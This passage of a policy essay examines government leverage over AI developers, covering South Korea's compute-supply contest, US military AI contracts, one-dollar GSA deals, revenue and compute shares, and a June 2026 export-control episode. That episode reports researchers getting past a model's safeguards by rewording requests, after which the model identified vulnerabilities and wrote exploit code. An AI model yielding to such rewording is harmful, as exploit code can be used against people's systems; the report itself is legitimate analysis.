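None of the six is a frontier developer, and the ministry does not expect its current scheme to produce one. In an October press briefing, Ryu said that companies given around 1,000 chips each could hardly keep up with frontier models, and that competing as equals with the richest American companies was unrealistic. He thought Korea could come close to the best Chinese open models if the government and private investors each put in about 5 trillion won. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) gives his answers in full.

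Governments that supply computing can tell a university or start-up how to work because the recipient has few other ways to get the machines. In June the European Commission awarded the Grand Challenge to a consortium led by Domyn, an Italian company, which will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). India and Japan have subsidised computing for domestic model builders, and Britain set up its AI Research Resource mainly to give researchers time on public supercomputers.

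The same offer might persuade Anthropic or OpenAI to accept a minor condition. Even a rich company gains by accepting a condition that costs less than the discount, so a frontier developer offered chips worth $30 million might agree to publish a short report on its tests. But the chips would be worth less to it than their rental price, because it would have to move work to an unfamiliar cluster too small for its main training runs. And $30 million would be far less than the cost of a company-wide security standard.

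South Korea is planning a larger scheme. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government wants to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. President Lee Jae Myung included the sum in the 2027 budget plan, on top of 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres, according to *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026). By supplying chips worth almost $3 billion, the government could obtain far more serious concessions than it can under the present scheme. It intends the chips for domestic companies, though, and by October had not decided whether to allow foreign investment in the project.

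To have the same hold over the leading American companies, a state would need a much larger cluster, and a shortage severe enough that they couldn't rent the equivalent. Belfield's paper projects that a frontier run in 2030 could take tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Ten thousand Vera Rubin chips fall far short of that, even though each is equivalent to many H100s. Kan and colleagues add that Korea can pay for land, power and buildings but can't guarantee itself the latest chips by spending more. A state in that position can supply its developers only as long as Nvidia keeps selling it chips and the American government keeps allowing their export.

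The Korean evidence supports the argument that supplying compute gives a government more leverage over firms that are short of chips. For frontier developers, the argument depends on a state project of the size Belfield imagines, which nobody has built.

### Taking the chips and leaving

One objection is that a developer can accept the conditions and then ignore them once its model is finished, because the state has nothing left to withhold.

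One answer is to hand over the compute in instalments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives chips worth 30 in each of two stages and that keeping a condition costs it 10 per stage. If the state hands over both instalments at once, the company can break the condition and save 20. If the second instalment depends on a review, breaking the condition in the first stage saves the company 10 but loses it chips worth 30, so it complies. In the second stage it has no further chips to lose, so it can again save money by breaking the condition.

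The Korean ministry avoids some of this by asking for the most important result before the final decision. All four teams in the second stage published their newest models in July, and the ministry announced in August that it would drop Motif. Even if Motif moved abroad, it couldn't take back a model that people may already have downloaded. But this approach works only for something a company can deliver once. A rule about guarding a model against theft has to hold for as long as the model exists, including after the company has stopped using state chips. Requiring publication is also a poor fit for frontier developers, most of which make their money by selling access to closed models. Publishing one would cost them far more than the state could give back in chips.

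Instalments also give a government leverage only if the company believes they will come. With the figures above, complying in the first stage is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the second instalment is better than one in three. South Korea has given its teams reasons for doubt. In September the ministry was reported to be reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation at all, and the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already said the evaluation system was falling behind global standards, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Bae then promised the review would go ahead.

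By October the schedule was firmer. 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, reports that the third stage would run to the end of January 2027, and that the ministry would choose two winners in February and support them until the end of that year. But Ryu said he was still considering whether to support them in the way originally planned. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, describes the resulting worry that the new frontier project will take money from the old one. The winners will not automatically get a place in the new project, although the ministry may give them some priority. A company that expects this much change has less reason to make major concessions now for chips it may receive next year.

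In the new project, the government plans to buy shares in the chosen developer instead of only lending it chips, so it could keep some rights after the training run ends. With a board seat or a veto over a sale to foreigners, it could influence the developer without threatening its access to compute. Private investors would also hold a stake. In October the ministry had not settled the details, including whether to set up a special company for the purpose.

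Developers also seldom stop needing compute, so a state that has treated one well can expect it to come back. The state can then set terms again if the developer still has no other supplier. But a small company that has used public chips to build a successful model may by then have attracted enough investment to rent chips itself.

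## The case that neither role gives much hold

Some sceptics say that deals, whether to buy AI services or to supply compute, are a poor way to make rules for AI, however strong the government's bargaining position. Others say that this position hardly matters, because a developer can refuse a contract or free chips but not a legal order.

### Regulation by contract

The United States increasingly sets its rules for military AI in agreements with individual companies, not in statutes or regulations. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this "regulation by contract" and argues that it is too weak for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

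One reason is that governments and developers negotiate in private. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached a deal within a few days in late February, just as the department was blacklisting Anthropic. OpenAI published some of the wording, but not the full text or the type of contract. The type matters because an ordinary federal contract has a dispute procedure set by statute, while a prototype agreement has only the procedure the two sides wrote into it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the limits in the deal were enforceable.

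A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. OpenAI's promises and restrictions don't apply to its rivals, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he expected at least one of them, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. Sometimes the developer isn't the contractor. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, and in such an arrangement some of the terms may be in a commercial agreement between the contractor and the developer.

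Contract terms can change quickly, too. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on military use in 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's policy. Both happened under the same administration, and a new one could go further. OpenAI's terms changed within days, after users boycotted the company and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Altman posted new wording on X that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

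Finally, a term is worth little if nobody can check that the other side is keeping it. Tillipman looks at this mostly from the developer's position. The government acts on its own reading of the law, and a dispute process might rule on that reading months or years later. OpenAI's main protection is technical. It says it runs the model in a cloud where it controls access and can use automated filters to detect forbidden uses. A government that wants something from a developer also has trouble checking compliance, because it can't watch the training.

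Most of Tillipman's argument is about contracts that fail to restrain the government, so it doesn't show that the government lacks leverage over developers. A strong buyer can use its leverage to remove limits as easily as to impose them. The OpenAI deal suggests that the Pentagon had plenty, since it got its "any lawful use" baseline almost immediately.

Some of these faults also affect agreements to supply compute. These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. South Korea's rule about training from scratch applied to the teams in its contest, but Kakao, which declined to enter the extra round, could train its models as it liked. The agreements are no more durable, as the ministry's six-monthly resets show. Secrecy is less of a problem because a scheme that invites applications has to publish its main terms, though Motif still had to ask for its detailed scores. Monitoring is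 easier, at least while the developer is using the state's machines, and the state can close an account without waiting for a dispute process.

Governments use contracts anyway because they are quick. OpenAI's contract took days, and South Korea chose its five teams about two months after inviting applications. GSA needed only seven months to turn its first draft clause into a mandatory one. Legislation is much slower. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is still a proposal. According to CyberScoop, it would let a federal cybersecurity agency order frontier developers to build in ways to slow or shut down their systems.

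Tillipman answers that such questions need public debate, which takes time. That is persuasive for rules about what the state may do to its own citizens, but less so for a security standard or a test before release, where a contract with even one company can provide some protection while Congress decides.

### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models without offering it anything or threatening to cancel a purchase. The Pentagon had already broken with the company and had little business left to withhold. It said that month that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

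On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards by rewording their requests. Fable pointed out software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is among Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with compute, but it reportedly took the matter to the White House instead of using its own leverage over the company.

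*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and other public models could find the same bugs.

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it disagreed but would comply. It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

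The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos controls. On 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

In between, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's promises to the government, including earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious ways around those safeguards, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, which meant the developer would supply compute to the state.

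Lutnick lifted the controls conditionally. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

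Anthropic may have given up less than these promises suggest. It described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and for nearly two years it had been letting the government test its models before release. Days before the letter, Amodei had also written that the government should be able to block dangerous models. The clearest concession is the withdrawal, since by Anthropic's own account it took a model with hundreds of millions of users off the market over a finding that it thought didn't justify doing so.

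The order may have influenced other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the process was not ideal. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary that system can be after what happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI also sells to the Pentagon, so it may have had other reasons to cooperate.

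### A disputed legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter relied on. One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreign person worldwide.

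It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives a reply, but the model's weights never leave the company's servers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the controls, but it was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

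Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that foreigners could use a model's answers to train a copy of it. The essay finds this argument weak because the export rules let companies release compiled software to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the order has at least a plausible basis, because some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyberweapon.

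Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The controls were gone a week later.

Supporters of the view that deals matter can reply that a company can fight legal orders in court, but how much that helps depends on how fast the court acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an order costs a developer 10 a week and accepting the government's condition would cost it 25. If a court takes six weeks to strike the order down, fighting costs the developer 60 even though it is certain to win, so it accepts the condition. If a judge suspends the order after a week, fighting costs only 10, so it fights. American courts can sometimes grant such a suspension within days, but they also tend to defer to the government on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) recalls that in March commentators had expected the supply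 chain risk designation to fail as soon as it reached a court, but it was still in force in June.

### The threat to compel a sale

Four months earlier the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with a different law, the Defense Production Act. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept the department's terms. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk and to use the act to take its software without its agreement.

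The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president several powers over private industry, the relevant ones of which Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The government can have its orders filled before those of a company's other customers, which it does regularly. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but presidents have hardly used it since. On its face, the wording covers chips and data centres, so a president might try to redirect compute from one developer to another without the state owning any.

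The government can also use the Defense Production Act to demand information. President Biden relied on that power in an executive order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training and safety tests. The government could ask for much the same reports in return for chips or a contract, but the act lets it demand them without giving anything.

Whether the act could have settled the Pentagon's dispute depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted Claude as it was, without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell Claude without those limits, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, its case would be weaker, because a retrained model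 looks much more like a new product. Courts might also see forced retraining as compelled speech.

Refusing a formal order can bring criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Rozenshtein suggests that Hegseth needed only a credible threat. Anthropic refused the terms anyway, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. It was also awkward for officials to call the company a security risk while threatening to seize its product as essential to defence.

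The threat also drew criticism in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act this way would destroy bipartisan support for it. The president needs that support because most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years. So far, Congress has extended them only to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap funding law, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

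### Are the two roles weak, or is the law stronger?

| Tool | What the government can do to a developer | What it needs first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Stop buying, or never start | A decision to stop | The developer may have plenty of other customers |
| Supplying compute | Withhold the next block of time, or close the account | Chips the developer wants and can't get as cheaply elsewhere | The hold ends with the training run |
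| Export licence | Bar foreign users from a model | A case that access is an export and a security risk | Doubtful legal basis, and damage to the whole US industry |
| Defense Production Act | Go to the front of the queue, or compel a sale | A national defence reason | Unclear whether it covers a changed product |

The June episode is poor evidence that buying and supplying give little leverage, because the government tried neither. It offered no deal, so Anthropic's entire concession came from the penalty. The episode shows that the penalty was very large, but not what the government could have obtained by offering Anthropic a big contract or a large block of chips.

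Anthropic's refusal in February is better evidence for the sceptics. The company gave up its Pentagon agreement rather than drop its limits on military use. But it also defied a legal threat the same day, so its refusal counts against legal pressure as well as purchasing. The more likely explanation for its different response in June is that it had less to give up. In February the Pentagon wanted a permanent change to something Anthropic considered part of its purpose. In June the company could get its models back by improving a filter and making promises that fitted its existing policy. The June penalty had also already begun, while the February one was a threat with uncertain legal support.

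Legal powers are also tied to particular subjects. Commerce could stop foreigners from using a model, but export law is an awkward way to make a developer adapt one for a secret network or publish its weights. Commerce did get broader promises in return for lifting the controls, but most of them still concerned security, its stated reason for imposing them.

Using these powers also has drawbacks for the government. Rozenshtein thought that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" that strengthened the case for Europe having its own AI. A customer that stops buying does none of this damage and needs much less justification. Commerce had to argue that answering a question is an export, but a department can let an agreement run out because it prefers another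 product.

The June order offers little comfort to anyone who prefers public law to contracts. Commerce sent a confidential letter to one company and published no criteria before or after. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter amounted to the compulsory pre-release review that Trump's executive order had said it was not creating. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that if such controls were necessary, they should have covered other developers' models too. These complaints about a legal power are close to those Tillipman makes about contracts.

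The government's stronger tools also make its deals harder to interpret. In October, Anthropic warned prospective investors that the government could impose similar controls again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A developer that knows Commerce can cut off its foreign customers overnight may accept a contract term mainly to stay on good terms with the government, even if the contract is worth little to it.

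## How much of a developer's revenue and compute depends on the state

Each of the three views depends partly on how much of a developer's revenue or compute the state provides or could provide. If buying gives a government leverage, its orders should make up a noticeable share of a developer's revenue, or look likely to soon. If supplying compute does, a public cluster should be able to replace a noticeable share of the compute the developer rents. Sceptics expect both shares to be too small to matter. Anthropic offers the best test because it published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and its executives had already told a court how much they expected it to earn from governments.

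### Anthropic's government revenue

Anthropic filed its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. It took in $16.96 billion from July to September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous three months, according to *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) on the investor blog AdValorem. Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.8 billion. In February, when the Pentagon dispute came to a head, Anthropic's annualized sales were only about $14 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Sues Pentagon Over Supply-Chain Risk Blacklist*.

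Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million ceiling of its two-year agreement with Anthropic in a single year, the money would make up a small share of Anthropic's revenue.

| Yearly revenue from government | Share of February's annual rate ($14 billion) | Share of four third quarters ($67.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon ceiling in one year ($200 million) | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Ceiling spread over two years ($100 million a year) | 0.7% | 0.15% |
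| Pentagon sales that Anthropic expected to lose at once ($150 million) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| All public-sector sales projected for 2026 ($500 million) | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The ceiling leaves out Claude sales through GSA, Palantir and defence contractors. The last two rows include more of this business. Their figures come from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector sales and gave them to a court in the lawsuit over the supply chain risk designation. According to domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*, he said the designation could immediately wipe out more than $150 million in expected annual revenue tied to Defense Department contracts, and that the company had expected public-sector revenue to approach $500 million in 2026. Anthropic was trying to convince a judge that it faced serious harm, so it had little reason to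 give low numbers.

Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about $50 billion. The $500 million that public-sector customers of every kind were projected to bring in without the dispute would be about 1% of that.

A fixed contract also gives a government less leverage as a developer's revenue grows. Suppose a condition would cost a developer 1% of its revenue, perhaps because outside testing delays each release. At Anthropic's February revenue rate, that would have been $140 million a year, less than the whole Pentagon ceiling. At its third-quarter rate, it would have been almost $680 million a year, more than three times the ceiling. A contract of that size might have covered the cost in February, but not in September.

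The contract is somewhat larger relative to profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. If the government spent the contract's full ceiling in one year, it would add $50 million of revenue a quarter, or about 5% of the second-quarter profit if the work cost nothing to deliver. Anthropic has less reason to care about that sum than a company short of cash might, because it had $131 billion on hand, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion.

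Anthropic's founders also have unusual freedom to turn down money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing AI responsibly. A special share held by the founders' own company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors who wanted Anthropic to accept a government's terms for the revenue could not outvote them.

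In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the government might lead to "material revenue losses". According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that customers might delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Government agencies contribute so little revenue that any losses large enough to matter to investors would have to come mostly from other customers.

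One Anthropic executive told the court that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Suppose, for illustration, that such firms provided 10% of Anthropic's revenue. Losing half of that would cost $3.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or 17 times the contract's ceiling. The loss would come from the government's legal powers, not its purchases.

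### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI has postponed its share listing until 2027, and its revenue figures mostly reach the public through leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person who put the company's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million allowed under its OpenAI contract in a single year, it would provide 0.5% of the company's revenue. The roughly $2 million that the Pentagon committed at signing equals less than half an hour of sales. The two companies count revenue differently, so the gap between OpenAI's 0.5% and Anthropic's 0.3% means little.

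These percentages are upper bounds for one agreement and leave out OpenAI's sales to other agencies and foreign governments. Even if those sales were ten times the Pentagon ceiling, governments would provide only 5% of OpenAI's revenue.

Google and xAI are harder to assess because each belongs to a group that sells the government much more than AI. Google supplies agencies with office software and cloud services, and GSA had already negotiated a 71% price cut on its Workspace software before adding Gemini. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, launches satellites for the Pentagon. A government could in principle threaten those sales to get a concession on AI, which would put far more revenue at risk than any AI contract. The threat would be awkward to carry out because different offices buy these products and services under separate contracts and the Pentagon has few substitutes for SpaceX's rockets.

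### The one-dollar deals

In 2025, several AI developers sold their products to the US government for almost nothing. In August, under the first of GSA's OneGov agreements for AI, OpenAI charged each federal agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations. The deal included staff training and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 the same month, to Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies. Google's price was $0.47 per agency for a package that included Gemini, search across an agency's documents, image and video generation, and tools for building AI agents. xAI later offered Grok for less, at $0.42 per agency.

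OpenAI charged $1 per agency, so 400 agencies would have paid $400 in total. Even at $1 per user, Anthropic would have earned only about $3.5 million if all of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools through GSA's deals had signed up for Claude. That is less than half an hour of its third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic was practically giving Claude away whether its price was per agency or per user.

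OpenAI and Anthropic have since started charging for use, while Google and xAI have kept their token prices. GSA gave these terms in its price list of 25 November 2026:

| Product | Opening price | Current price | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | $1 | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
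| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

OpenAI's renewal took effect on 1 October and lasts 27 months. It has no access fee or minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can now use it. An agency whose usage would cost $1 million at ordinary prices now pays $500,000, whereas a year earlier it would have paid $1.

GSA says its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each employee with access. This probably overstates what the sellers gave up, because many agencies would have bought much less, or nothing, at full price, and a company loses little by giving away a service the customer would not have bought. Still, the discounts were large enough that the sellers were paying to have the government as a customer for the first year.

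No seller would miss $1, so the government's leverage in that year came entirely from what the sellers hoped to earn later.

Meanwhile the agencies may have been losing leverage. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT is worth 100 to an agency, a rival product is worth 95, and the agency has connected neither to its own systems. OpenAI can charge at most 5 more than the rival, or insist on a contract term that makes ChatGPT worth up to 5 less to the agency. After an almost free year, staff have written instructions, templates and small programs around ChatGPT that would cost 30 to rebuild for the rival. OpenAI can now charge up to 35 more than the rival, or insist on a much worse term. A seller that expects this can afford to give its product away at first.

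The renewals suggest that the sellers did not gain as much as this example implies. Private customers usually have to promise something for a discount. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to non-cancellable multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending in return for lower rates. The government got 40% off for more than two years without any minimum. OpenAI's renewal also includes GSA's terms and conditions for AI, although by then the company was charging real money for its product and had more reason to accept them.

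The agencies were also trying several products at once. An agency that used Gemini alongside ChatGPT for a year would have had a switching cost well below 30. In 2026 the Pentagon moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models within about four months, which showed that the government could leave a supplier when it wanted to. Elsewhere, demand for Claude continued after the president's February order that all agencies stop using it, and GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October.

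The long price guarantees protect agencies less than they seem to. GSA negotiated a percentage discount on OpenAI's usage prices, but OpenAI sets those prices, so if it raised them by 20%, an agency's bill would also rise by 20%. A newer model may also use more tokens, the small pieces of text developers charge for, to do the same job. Competition limits both risks for now, and OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026.

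Agencies' choices this winter will show how much they rely on ChatGPT and Claude, which they now have to pay for by use. They could instead use Gemini for $0.47 or Grok for $0.42. If most agencies keep paying for ChatGPT and Claude, they must either think those products are much better or find it difficult or expensive to switch, and in both cases OpenAI and Anthropic have some leverage over them. If agencies switch in large numbers, the free year created little dependence. This comparison will only be possible until the Google and xAI prices expire in February and March 2027. If those companies also start charging by use, agencies will lose their cheapest alternatives, and all four sellers will be in a stronger position.

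### Ten thousand chips

Private compute contracts are far larger than anything states have offered. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in the Colossus data centres that SpaceX uses to train Grok. It will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, according to SpaceX's share filing (quoted in Willison 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion.

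Suppose a government offered a developer 10,000 chips, free, for a year. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour the offer would be worth

10,000 × 8,760 × $2 = $175 million

Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year, so the government's offer would equal about 1.2% of that one contract.

The right price depends on the chip. The South Korean ministry's estimate of roughly $30 million to rent about 1,000 B200 chips for six months works out to about $6.85 per chip-hour. At that price, renting the same 10,000 chips would cost $600 million a year, or 4% of the SpaceX contract.

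SpaceX is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, well above the $800 billion that Mowshowitz had read in the first version of the prospectus. Anthropic expects $69.8 billion to fall due in the 12 months from October 2026, and nearly half of the total before the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion depends on conditions that haven't yet been met or on agreements that can still end early. Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX together account for at least $389.9 billion.

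| Compared with | 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour ($175 million) | The same chips at $6.85 an hour ($600 million) |
|---|---|---|
| A year of payments to SpaceX ($15 billion) | 1.2% | 4% |
| Commitments due within 12 months ($69.8 billion) | 0.25% | 0.9% |
| Short-term compute in the third quarter ($5 billion) | 3.5% | 12% |

To cover a tenth of Anthropic's bill for the next 12 months, a government would need to lend it about 400,000 chips at the lower price, or 116,000 at the higher one. South Korea was giving each team in its contest about 1,000. South Korea's planned frontier project is the largest of the state schemes described so far. Its newer chips would cost almost $3 billion, about as much as Anthropic expects to pay its suppliers every 15 days.

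States own more AI computing than they lend to companies, but their share of the total has been shrinking. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers in their catalogue, up from about 40% in 2019. Governments, universities and mixed public-private projects owned the rest. The true public share was probably lower, because the catalogue covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and companies can keep a cluster secret more easily than public bodies can. Private spending on the scale of Anthropic's commitments has probably reduced it further since.

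Governments could not lend all of that remaining fifth to developers either, because many countries share it and scientists already use much of it for their own research. A government that wanted to offer a frontier developer a large block of computing time would have to turn away its own researchers or build new capacity.

### When a small share can still matter

A developer weighs an offer against the cost of the condition attached to it, not against the developer's size, so free chips worth $600 million could persuade even Anthropic to accept a condition costing $100 million. An offer might also be worth more to a developer than its share of the developer's revenue or compute suggests.

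Government sales may matter more to a developer than their current share of revenue suggests if they are growing quickly. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue from government customers, meaning the yearly value of its continuing sales to them, had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. The whole company's annual revenue rate rose by a little over half between the end of 2025 and February 2026. If public-sector sales started at 1% of revenue and quadrupled every year while all other sales doubled, they would reach about 7.5% of revenue after three years. A developer that expected this growth might accept a government's condition today to protect its position in that market.

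A single large order can quadruple a small figure in one month, and private demand then grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. The $500 million projection equaled 3.6% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in February and 0.7% by the third quarter. Showing that growth gives governments leverage would require several years of separate public-sector figures, and a case where a developer made a major concession to win a contract it expected to grow. Anthropic must now publish quarterly results as a listed company, so separate public-sector figures may appear.

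Reputation could also make a small contract matter more. Before the dispute, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and both GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for sensitive unclassified work. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier might reasonably find these approvals reassuring, so losing them might cost the developer sales elsewhere. Some customers did pause negotiations after the designation. Anthropic's executives also said the designation could shake investors' confidence and make raising money more expensive.

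But Anthropic has gained customers since then, some of them because it refused the government. Quartz reports that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic has more than doubled since February, to over 1,000. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, removals of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% in a day, and downloads of Claude rose by 51% over the same weekend.

The designation may still have done damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, drove much of the growth, and the company might have grown faster without the dispute. A better test than total sales would be whether customers who depend on the Pentagon bought less after February than similar firms that don't. Any gap would measure how much the government's disapproval reduces sales to other customers, beyond the loss of its own spending.

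Scarcity is the strongest reason to take small shares seriously. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which turned a profit into a loss. It apparently had an urgent need for more capacity than its long-term contracts provided. A government with 10,000 idle chips could have supplied only a small part of Anthropic's total compute, but a year's use of them would have been worth 3.5% to 12% of that short-term spending.

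In a shortage, chips are also worth more than their rent. According to Kahn, Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. If it had customers waiting and could find no other chips, a cluster that normally rents for $600 million might bring in more than $1.2 billion in extra sales.

However, the same $5 billion shows that Anthropic could get chips from private companies for payment alone, without being asked to change its safety policies or publish its models. Evidence of provider leverage would be a frontier developer that private suppliers had turned away, or that faced sharply rising rents, going to a state cluster and accepting a condition it had previously refused. None of the Korean or European recipients fits that description, because none was a frontier developer with a private supply to lose.

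Private suppliers may come closer than governments to having leverage of this kind. Either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX, which makes a rival model, could withdraw capacity for which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. Even with its cash, Anthropic would find it difficult to replace that much compute on short notice. No government lends any frontier developer compute on that scale.

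A government might still cut off such supplies by putting pressure on the companies that own them. Hegseth announced that military contractors must stop doing business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that the order, taken literally, would have forced a company that sells Anthropic vital chips to cut it off, though the formal notice might turn out to be much narrower. A department with a $200 million contract would have been using a chip supplier's wish to keep its own military business to take away compute that the state didn't own.

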